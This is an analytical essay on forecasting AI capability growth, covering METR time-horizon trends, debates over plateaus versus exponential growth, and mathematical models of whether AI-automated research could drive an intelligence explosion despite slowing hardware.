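Time horizons have been doubling faster than the old trend of once every seven months. After revising its tasks in January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. A working month of about 167 hours is 3.8 doublings longer. AI systems would reach it in mid-2027 at 131 days per doubling, or in spring 2028 at seven months per doubling.

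If so, AI would reach 50 per cent success on one-month tasks before the projected slowdown had much effect, though the slowdown would still delay longer tasks. But OpenAI's projection is also out of date. It predates the tripling of the company's compute spending to $50 billion in 2026, so it is no longer good evidence that growth will slow in 2028.

Recent data also cast doubt on the proportionality between compute and time horizons. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's R&D compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year based on a seven-month doubling time. OpenAI's total compute grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which is about 17 per cent faster when measured in doublings a year. The doubling time for time horizons fell from seven months to 131 days, an acceleration of more than 60 per cent. Time horizons therefore appear to have sped up much more than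 compute did, though the comparison is rough because total compute includes the chips that serve customers.

The missing factor may be AI research labour. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster without more hardware. They acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such process begins, so their result isn't evidence against one.

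Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a METR study of Anthropic's internal data that challenges the assumption that capability growth is proportional to compute growth. On Anthropic's own capability index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster compute growth wasn't the cause and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If METR is right, capability growth nearly doubled without a proportional increase in compute growth. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

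### Is capability growth already slowing?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that METR's data fit a plateau at least as well as an exponential. It used the 15 leading models that METR had measured up to November 2025. A single S-curve fitted to their time horizons had its inflection point, where absolute gains start to shrink, on 6 June 2025.

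This result depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 10 per cent error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, so a 10 per cent error on a three-hour time horizon (18 minutes) counts about 2,000 times as much as one on a four-minute horizon (0.4 minutes). The last few models therefore largely determine the curve. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had not tried to minimise it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

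Later models soon cast doubt on the single S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. OpenAI's GPT-5, released two months after the curve's inflection point, had a time horizon of about three hours, which implies a ceiling of about six hours at most. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that, although its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the leading estimate had reached 16 hours by May.

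Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats capability as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step before answering. Each follows its own S-curve, with inflection points in November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. Because reasoning took off as the base technology matured, the product of the two looked exponential.

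The idea applies beyond these two technologies. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, slows as successive technologies mature, and levels off after the last. Sustained exponential growth therefore requires continued breakthroughs. They can't determine from their data whether another will come, and they say continued exponential growth is also plausible.

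The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, so measurements from the first half of the year can't show which is more accurate. METR published its next major update in November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This counts against a plateau in mid-2026, but the forecasts had begun to differ only four months earlier, which is about one doubling time.

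#### How reliable the measurements are

METR's tasks have become less informative about the best systems. To estimate a time horizon, METR needs some tasks a model can do and others it can't, and the leading models now complete many of the hardest. In March, METR (2026) warned that its results had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models completed more of the tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake had cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure even as they improve.

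A 20 per cent cut equals about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the recent pace. It can't turn an exponential into a plateau, but it could hide or create a modest change in the growth rate. A confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours is a bigger problem because it spans almost four doublings. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been real or a statistical artefact.

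Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always require the same gain in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Difficulty hardly rose with length among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

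This helps explain some of the earlier progress. The best models' time horizons rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, mostly across a range where doublings required less improvement than later ones did. If time horizons have still kept doubling at the same pace or faster, the underlying ability has been improving faster than before.

#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

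The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader check because it combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that ECI scores have risen steadily for years. Among models METR has measured, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success. A doubling every four months would therefore match a rise of about 15 points a year.

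A steady rise in ECI points is linear on the index but exponential when measured in time horizons, and neither description is more correct. The ECI has no natural zero, so a percentage growth rate for it would mean little. It can show only whether scores are rising faster or more slowly than before, and they are not rising more slowly. Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about rapid AI progress, argued in May that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was not far off the ECI's existing trend. That is a reason to doubt both a sudden acceleration and a plateau.

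Whether Anthropic's progress appears to be accelerating depends on which models one counts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one can argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. Including unreleased models makes the acceleration visible, and neither reading shows a slowdown.

#### Progress on real work

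The strongest argument for slower progress comes from real research work. Naam calculates that AI systems can handle tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI with 80 per cent success, after adjusting for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Time horizons inferred from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's time horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

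OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), however, reports that agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could manage at these success rates more than doubled in seven months.

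The two findings are compatible. METR's method assumes that success declines along an S-curve as the logarithm of task length rises. Fitting such a curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives a 50 per cent time horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 133 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80 per cent time horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The estimate is rough because it extends a curve from two groups of long tasks to much shorter ones. But it shows how agents could become much better at long tasks while remaining almost as unreliable on short ones. Such progress is much more useful to a company that can check and discard failed work than to one that needs dependable results.

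Progress also depends on whether success is easy to check. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models on tasks whose answers a computer can verify, such as mathematics and coding, and it is harder to train them this way to choose a research direction. Recalcitrance may therefore be much higher for research judgement than the headline trends suggest, though one round of tests can't show whether it is also rising.

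### Erdil's case for long timelines

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) expected a slowdown on economic grounds. His median estimate was about 20 years for AI to automate all remote work, meaning jobs that people can do from home. He gave a 30 per cent chance of this happening within ten years.

Erdil began with the wages for such work, which he put at roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide, and asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that figure. At a constant exponential growth rate, it would take seven or eight years. But since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that linear pace it would take centuries. Erdil thought linear growth too pessimistic and chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30 per cent with every doubling.

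That path is regular growth with a damping coefficient of about 0.5. Revenue must double 7.6 times to grow from $100 billion to $20 trillion. If the first doubling takes one year and each later one takes 43 per cent longer than the last, this takes about 34 years, compared with under eight if every doubling took a year. This is longer than Erdil's median, which also relied on an estimate of when AI chips would exceed the combined computing power of all human brains, but it supports his point that even moderate slowing turns years into decades.

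Erdil offered two reasons to expect slowing. The first was the precedent of internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly after the dotcom boom ended. The second was that AI research needs experimental compute and real-world data as well as ideas. He argued that many software improvements take a lot of compute to discover and work only in large models. If he is right, slower hardware growth holds back capability through both smaller training runs and slower improvement in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues' model makes the same assumption, and METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against it.

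He also observed that AI revenue per chip had not grown since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, despite much better models. Revenue had risen only because companies installed more chips, so slower hardware growth would slow revenue in proportion.

That pattern seems to have broken in 2026. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 3.5-fold by August, while higher spending and cheaper computation would have raised their computing power only about 2.4- to 2.8-fold. Revenue per unit of compute appears to have increased. Although one good year at two companies doesn't refute Erdil's forecast, which covers decades, revenue at the leading developers has so far grown faster than his slowing path allows. The internet boom also showed that ten years of doubling can come before a slowdown.

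## How AI that improves AI changes the trajectory

So far the research input S has come from outside the model, as a budget or a number of researchers. If AI systems do the research, S depends on how good they already are, and each improvement increases the research input for the next. This feedback might offset the hardware slowdown completely or only partly. In the standard model of research, the outcome depends on whether the crowding exponent λ is larger than the difficulty exponent β.

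### The feedback equation

AI systems supply an amount of research labour equal to the compute they run on multiplied by what each unit of compute achieves:

S = C · A

Here C is the compute that developers devote to AI research, and A is algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number at twice the speed. Putting this product into Jones's model gives the feedback equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

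speed at which A rises = α · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = α · C^λ · A^(λ − β)

Doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β, because further improvements are harder. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 41 per cent, even if the number of chips stays fixed. If β is 2 instead, each doubling halves the growth rate.

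When λ is 1, the threshold between speeding up and slowing down is the same as in the earlier example of the computer designers. As the online essay *Why AI may not foom* argues for software, growth is likely to be sub-exponential if each doubling of quality is more than twice as hard as the last.

*The AI explosion might never happen* quotes the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the outcome on fixed hardware a "software singularity" if each doubling takes less time than the last, and a "software fizzle" if each takes more. Davidson adds that a software singularity would in practice eventually turn into a fizzle, because returns to software research would worsen before anything became infinite.

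### Three cases for slowing hardware

The path of A follows from the feedback equation in four steps. Let A start at 1.

1. Hardware affects A only through C^λ. Let H be the sum of C^λ over all the years so far.
2. If λ and β differ, A^(β−λ) = 1 + (β − λ) · α · H. If they are equal, ln A = α · H.
3. If λ is below β, the right-hand side rises without limit as H does, and A rises as a power of H.
4. If λ is above β, the right-hand side falls. It reaches zero when H equals 1/((λ − β) · α), and at that point A is infinite.

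H grows in proportion to time if hardware is constant, and in the long run as t^(λp + 1) if hardware grows as t^p.

| | Constant hardware | Hardware grows as t^p | Hardware grows exponentially at rate s |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ above β | Infinite at a finite date | The same, but sooner | The same, but sooner |
| λ equal to β | Exponential | Exponential of t^(λp + 1) | Exponential of an exponential |
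| λ below β | t^(1/(β − λ)) | t^((λp + 1)/(β − λ)) | Exponential at rate λs/(β − λ) |

#### When λ is above β

In this case, slow hardware growth can only postpone the singularity, and the next table shows by how much. Here λ = 1, and A initially grows at a rate of one doubling a year. The hardware paths are those used earlier, and all except the constant one also start at that rate.

| Hardware path | Years until A is infinite, β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
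|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Regular growth with d = 0.2 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Straight line (d = 1) | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Constant | 2.9 | 14.4 |

When β is 0.5, the singularity comes so early that the paths with growing hardware have hardly diverged. When β is 0.9, λ is only slightly larger than β, and the feedback takes far longer to build up. In that case, a complete stop in hardware growth delays the singularity by eleven years.

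Only shrinking hardware could prevent the singularity. If chips wore out without replacement and C halved every year, H would never exceed about 1.44. With β at 0.5, A would then level off at 4.

Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Sandberg compares it with the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark the limits of a theory without making it useless elsewhere. The equation could describe a large rise in A quite well until some limit it omits takes effect.

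#### When λ equals β

If λ and β are both 1, A doubles every year indefinitely when hardware is constant. Any growth in hardware, however slow, makes A grow super-exponentially. If hardware grows linearly, A doubles about 45 times in the first ten years instead of ten times, but it never becomes infinite.

Exact equality is unlikely, and small differences soon matter. With constant hardware and λ = 1, a β of 1.1 takes A to about 190 after ten years, a β of 1 takes it to 1,024, and a β of 0.9 takes it to 135,000. Researchers would have to measure β very precisely to predict the outcome.

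#### When λ is below β

An earlier example had λ = 1, β = 2 and hardware as the only research input. When hardware followed regular growth with d = 0.2, A reached 69 after twenty years. If AI labour is included by multiplying hardware by A, then A reaches about 2,400 in the same period. With constant hardware, including AI labour raises the final value of A from 5 to 15.

AI labour therefore greatly raises the level of A, but it doesn't keep growth exponential. On the path that reaches 2,400, the growth rate falls from 69 per cent a year to 22 per cent by year twenty and continues falling towards zero. In the long run, A rises as the sixth power of time instead of the cube.

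When λ is below β, AI labour amplifies the effect of hardware growth on A. If hardware grows exponentially at rate s, the growth rate of A settles at λs/(β − λ), compared with λs/β when hardware is the only input. With λ at 1 and β at 2, handing research to AI systems doubles the growth rate of A, which then stays constant until hardware growth slows. The amplification is stronger when λ is closer to β, so with λ still at 1 and β at 1.1, A would grow at ten times the rate of hardware.

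Acceleration alone is therefore weak evidence that λ exceeds β. For example, the near-doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR reported is compatible with all three cases.

#### What the equation leaves out

The equation accounts for increases in the number or speed of researchers, but not in their intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence.

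The need for experiments, however, makes a singularity less likely. Better algorithms provide more AI researchers but no more chips, so doubling A may less than double the research input, S. If S grew with the square root of A, doubling A would raise S by only 41 per cent. The exponent of A in the feedback equation would then be 1 + λ/2 − β, and a singularity would require λ to be more than twice β.

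### Computers that speed up their own improvement

Solomonoff's argument of 1985 was an early version of this feedback, applied to hardware. In the simple form described earlier, machines do all the design work. The fuller model that Sandberg sets out also includes human researchers and a budget for AI. It has two rules:

- The research community, counting both humans and machines, grows each year by the AI budget multiplied by the computing power that a dollar buys.
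- Computing power per dollar grows at a proportional rate that depends on the size of the community. The original human community alone would double it every four years.

Let N be the size of the community, with the human researchers counted as 1, and let R be the yearly budget. Combining the two rules gives

speed at which N rises = R + 0.087 · (N² − 1)

Once N is large, the squared term dominates and N reaches infinity at a finite date. At starting prices, a budget of R = 1 buys machines equivalent to the entire human community each year. Sandberg puts the singularity 4.62 years after the start for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Solving the equation exactly makes each date one to two months earlier.

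A budget a hundred times smaller therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. Even if the machines add very little at first, human researchers keep making computing cheaper, so the same budget buys more machine labour every year. The model measures the wait from the point when AI systems can do research at nearly the human level, and it does not predict when they will reach that point.

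Solomonoff assumed that each doubling takes the same amount of work, which corresponds to a β of 0. In the simple form of the argument, a modest rise in difficulty would delay the singularity but not prevent it. If β were 0.2, as Bloom and colleagues estimated for transistor density, and λ were 1, each doubling would take 57 per cent as long as the last instead of half as long, and the singularity would come after 4.7 years instead of 4.

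The assumption that design labour is enough is harder to defend, because even a million AI engineers would have to wait for factories to produce their chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Moore's law has also required increasing amounts of capital, and that manufacturers can produce new generations of chips only so quickly.

### Growth per unit of knowledge and growth per year

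In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) asked how far the assumptions could be weakened before the singularity disappeared. He started from the idea of Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist whose 1993 essay popularised the term "technological singularity", and related the world's computing power, V, to its knowledge, W.

He began by assuming that each unit of knowledge W multiplies computing power V by the same factor, so that V = e^W. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, computing power grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to V, both quantities become infinite at a finite date. Adding a steady human contribution makes early growth look like ordinary progress but doesn't remove the singularity.

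Moravec considered V = e^W "surely too optimistic", so he tried weaker relationships. The exponential form fits independent inventions whose benefits multiply, such as a faster sorting method and a smaller circuit. But new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a larger body of knowledge takes more computation.

In the table, computers do all the work and V starts at 1. At that speed, they would need a year to add one unit of knowledge.

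| Computing power | What one more unit of knowledge adds to it | Path over time |
|---|---|---|
| V = e^W | A constant percentage | Infinite after 1 year |
| V = e^√W | A shrinking percentage | Infinite after 2 years |
| V = e^(W^¼) | A percentage that shrinks faster | Infinite after 24 years |
| V = W² | A growing amount, but a shrinking percentage | Infinite after 1 year |
| V = W | A constant amount | Exponential |

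The last two rows start with one unit of knowledge and the others with none. Moravec suggested V = W² for a world in which both the number of computers and the power of each rise in proportion to knowledge. He was surprised that this case still produced a singularity, and that the singularity disappeared only somewhere between V = W² and V = W.

Moravec found that the singularity remained when computing power increased "more slowly" than exponentially, but he was measuring growth per unit of knowledge, not per year. When V = e^√W, each unit of knowledge raises computing power by a smaller percentage than the last, but the computers produce those units faster and faster, so computing power grows super-exponentially over time. A quantity that grows sub-exponentially in calendar time can't become infinite at a finite date, because every exponential eventually overtakes it.

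Counting by generations causes the same confusion. Suppose each generation of machines must do the same amount of work to design its successor, and the first generation takes a year to do it. The table compares machines whose speed is proportional to the generation number with machines whose speed is proportional to its square.

| Generation | Speed rises with n | Years elapsed | Speed rises with n² | Years elapsed |
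|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 100 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 10,000 | 1.635 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1 million | 1.644 |

When speed rises with the square of the generation number n, the gain per generation shrinks from fourfold at the start to about 2 per cent at the hundredth generation, yet infinitely many generations fit into 1.645 years. When speed rises in proportion to n, each generation adds only a fixed amount of speed, but the machines still become about ten times as fast every 2.3 years, which is exponential growth in calendar time.

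A narrow band of growth paths is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. For example, if knowledge W grows at the speed W · (1 + log W), it rises as the exponential of an exponential. Squaring the logarithm in that formula produces a singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in an exchange with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, thought real growth might fall within this band. He argued that a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value rises as n · log n.

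### Naam's model of rising difficulty

By early 2014, the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam had argued in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that Vinge's scenario fails because the difficulty of interesting problems rises faster than their size. His example was computational chemistry. A dollar bought trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, but exact calculations remained impractical for systems with more than a few electrons. Even with the fastest approximate methods, the work rises with the square of the problem's size.

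Naam then supposed that designing intelligence is also a problem of this kind. An AI system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. That successor could achieve a 19 per cent improvement, the next one less, and the total improvement would never exceed a doubling.

A simple rule reproduces these figures. Designing an AI system of intelligence I takes I² units of work, and each designer does 4 units of work per unit of its own intelligence before its successor takes over. A human team of intelligence 1 does 4 units, enough to design an AI system of intelligence 2. That system does 8 units, enough to design one of intelligence √8, or about 2.83. The next two systems reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the sequence approaches 4.

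The ceiling depends on each system starting the design from scratch. If a system could build on the work already done, its 8 units would add to the first 4, and 12 units are enough for an intelligence of 3.46. The next three generations would reach 5.1, 6.8 and 8.6. The gains would approach 2 points a generation, so intelligence would grow linearly without a ceiling, as in the feedback equation with λ at 1 and β at 2.

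The ceiling also depends on hardware staying fixed. If C times as much hardware let each system do C times as much work, the ceiling would rise from 4 to 4C. Under that assumption, if hardware grew sub-exponentially but without limit, intelligence would eventually follow the same path. Naam's conclusion that quadratic difficulty prevents a runaway explosion still holds after both changes, but his conclusion that intelligence could only double does not.

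#### Gwern's reply

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern examines this article and a follow-up in which Naam presented a reader's spreadsheet of difficulty assumptions. In the spreadsheet, progress converged in almost every case where difficulty rose more than proportionally with intelligence. Gwern quotes Naam's note that the calculations exclude gains from new hardware over time.

Gwern objects that a capable AI system would not have to accept a fixed amount of computation. The same relationship can be described as each further doubling of intelligence taking more computation, which does not imply a ceiling as long as the system can obtain enough. Gwern notes that humanity's intelligence gave it control of a large share of the biosphere's energy, and that increasing computing resources by a factor of thousands or millions could make further gains possible.

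Gwern also objects to Naam's standard. Naam had originally written that the second AI system would be only 70 per cent as intelligent as its designer, which was "not escape velocity". Gwern points out that the designer could copy itself, though the figures in Naam's updated post avoid this problem. Gwern's main complaint is that neither Good nor Vinge required intelligence to increase for ever. An intelligence explosion that stopped well above the human level would still matter enormously.

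Small gains in ability can have large effects. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. The ratings imply that Komodo would win about 94 per cent of single games and about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. AI systems also have advantages that don't depend on how hard a problem is, because their owners can make many copies of them and keep improving them.

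These objections answer different parts of Naam's case. The point about consequences is convincing, but it concerns what a given level of intelligence can do, so it doesn't change whether growth plateaus. The point about resources bears directly on the trajectory, and its strength depends on hardware. With the ceiling at 4C, a thousandfold increase in intelligence needs a thousandfold increase in hardware. If power plants and chip factories take years to build, an AI system with no resource limit in principle could still improve slowly.

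#### Intel as a test case

Naam also gave Intel as a real example. The company used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped design the next ones. The time per doubling stayed roughly constant, and no explosion followed.

This shows that a feedback loop doesn't have to produce runaway growth, but it isn't a close test of the feedback equation. Faster chips sped up only the work that computers did. Human engineers did the rest, and faster chips didn't make them think faster. A loop in which AI systems did all the research would not have this limit.

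In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) called his rebuttal slight and declined to say Naam was wrong. He compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by combining probabilities that nobody knows well.

Naam has since turned to measurements, and estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026 that the feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, and contrasts their conclusion with METR's findings at Anthropic. That disagreement is largely about the sizes of λ and β.

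### Generation time

Even with λ above β, a singularity needs a further condition, because the feedback equation treats improvement as continuous, with every small gain in A immediately speeding up the search for the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help build its successor.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this with the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, each increase in volume takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the sound grows in steps too short to notice. The corresponding steps in AI research could last months or years, and the paper argues that the length of each step, the generation time, largely determines whether a singularity is possible.

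Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If it grows continuously, it becomes infinite after one year. If the gain of A² instead arrives once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is still super-exponential, but A is finite in every year.

#### Two conditions for a singularity

When improvement comes in steps, A becomes infinite at a finite date only under two conditions.

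- The generation times must shrink so fast that their sum is finite. Infinitely many rounds of improvement then fit into a finite period. The paper calls this the Zeno condition.
- A must eventually pass every finite level as the rounds continue. This is the boundlessness condition.

A singularity occurs if the rounds of improvement take a finite total time and A grows without limit, and both conditions are necessary. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is about 100 years, so A becomes infinite after about a century even if the nth round adds only 1/n to it.

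A singularity results from the falling time between improvements. The size of each improvement matters little, provided that improvements don't shrink too quickly. In Solomonoff's model, the time falls because faster computers shorten every design round. A continuous equation can't separate the size of improvements from their timing, because a large gain over a long time and a small gain over a short time can produce the same slope.

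A falling doubling time does not by itself mean that growth will become infinite. Suppose that each generation takes a year and squares A, so that A rises from 2 to 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from a year to six months and then to three, and it keeps halving. But A never becomes infinite, because each squaring still takes a year. The paper contains a similar warning about monthly growth rates that rise from 10 to 20 and then 30 per cent. If that pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential but would never become infinite.

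#### What a floor does

Generation times almost certainly can't approach zero. In the example where A becomes infinite after 2.9 years, λ is 1, β is 0.5 and hardware is constant. The first four doublings of A take about 10, 7, 5 and 3.6 months, and the fifth takes 2.5. If each generation doubles A and must take at least three months, the fifth doubling and every later one take three months instead.

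The floor takes effect after the fourth doubling, a little over two years from the start. From then on, A doubles every three months, so it grows exponentially, sixteenfold a year, instead of reaching infinity. On the date when A would have become infinite without the floor, it has doubled six times and stands at 64. By the end of year five, it has reached about 33,000.

Once generation time reaches its floor, growth depends on the gain per round. Growth is exponential if each round adds a fixed percentage and linear if it adds a fixed amount. If the gains shrink, as they do when Naam's systems start from scratch, growth can be even slower and may end at a ceiling. If the faster AI researchers make larger percentage gains in each successive three-month round, growth remains super-exponential but never becomes infinite. The paper regards super-exponential growth without a singularity as the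 default outcome when returns are strong enough for growth to accelerate.

The minimum time an improvement takes depends on what is being improved. Rewriting the software that surrounds a fixed AI model can take seconds, designing a better way to train a model can take months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines can take decades. The fastest kinds of improvement affect only a small part of what makes AI systems better at research, so they would probably run out of useful changes unless the slower kinds also advanced.

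Limited hardware can also keep generation times long. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can use more efficient algorithms either to finish a training run sooner or to train a more capable system in the same time. Only the first option shortens the generation time. A developer that keeps choosing the second may get larger gains from every generation, but it won't get closer to meeting the Zeno condition.

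The paper describes a plausible sequence for an intelligence explosion under these limits. AI capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI systems take over more of the research, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then later slows as it approaches a ceiling. The middle stages could still be dangerously fast. Even if AI systems only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of its path, each year would bring a decade of progress.

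Early data can't be used to determine how the sequence will end, because both conditions concern what happens over infinitely many rounds. Strong returns to research over the past year are evidence for an explosion, but returns could weaken later or the floor could be high. The paper therefore suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

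## Whether AI research can make up for slowing hardware: the measurements

AI researchers could keep progress accelerating on fixed hardware only if two conditions hold. The crowding exponent λ must exceed the difficulty exponent β for AI software, and AI labour must be able to replace experimental compute, which becomes scarce when hardware growth slows. Estimates of λ/β fall on both sides of 1, and nobody has yet reliably measured how far labour can replace experimental compute.

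### Returns to software research

Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but when growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research input. If efficiency triples every year while the research input doubles, the ratio is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compared the pace of software progress with the growth of research effort, using the number of human researchers as a proxy. It found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown. If so, λ exceeds β, and AI systems that fully automated AI development might produce far more advanced successors within months, even with fixed computing power.

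The same research implies that any lasting acceleration in software progress has to come from AI systems that add to human researchers' effort. Forethought's analysis and a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho both find that software progress doesn't accelerate by itself when research effort is fixed, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

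The ratio is hard to estimate because both growth rates are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5- to 3-fold a year for pretraining, the initial stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. For all training methods together, one estimate is 3.5-fold and another is tenfold. Staff numbers at the leading developers have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. The table gives λ/β for each combination.

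| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Research input grows 2-fold | 3-fold | 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 3.5-fold (all methods) | 1.81 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| 10-fold (all methods) | 3.32 | 2.10 | 1.93 |

Every estimate of progress puts the ratio above 1 if research input only doubles each year, but half of them put it below 1 if the input grows 3.3-fold. The ratio therefore depends heavily on how research input is measured. Counting only human researchers leaves out experimental compute, so if compute grew faster than staff, this measure attributes to researchers progress that came from additional chips.

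Cunningham and colleagues instead average the growth of all inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose that salaries make up a third of research costs and that staff doubles every year, while compute grows 3.3-fold. The total research input then grows 2.8-fold. If efficiency triples, λ/β is 1.07, compared with 1.58 when only staff numbers are counted. Cunningham and colleagues themselves assume threefold growth in both efficiency and research input, which makes the ratio exactly 1. The best available figures therefore put AI software so close to the threshold that small errors in them could change which side it falls on.

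### Can AI labour replace experiments?

In the feedback equation, doubling AI labour doubles research input. This may be wrong if researchers also need chips to test their ideas. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output, however much there is of the other.

In the table, labour and experimental compute start out equally important. AI labour then increases while experimental compute stays fixed.

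| Increase in AI labour | Research input, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the research input can never more than double, so an explosion in software alone would soon stall. With an elasticity of 2, it eventually grows almost in proportion to labour. But after labour doubles once, the research input differs by less than 10 per cent across the three cases. Developers have also tended to increase staff and compute together, so their history is weak evidence of what would happen if labour grew a thousandfold and compute didn't grow at all.

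In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Their estimates change with the specification, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The elasticity is hard to estimate partly because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow as the largest AI models grow. If they must, a developer with a fixed stock of chips can run fewer useful experiments each year.

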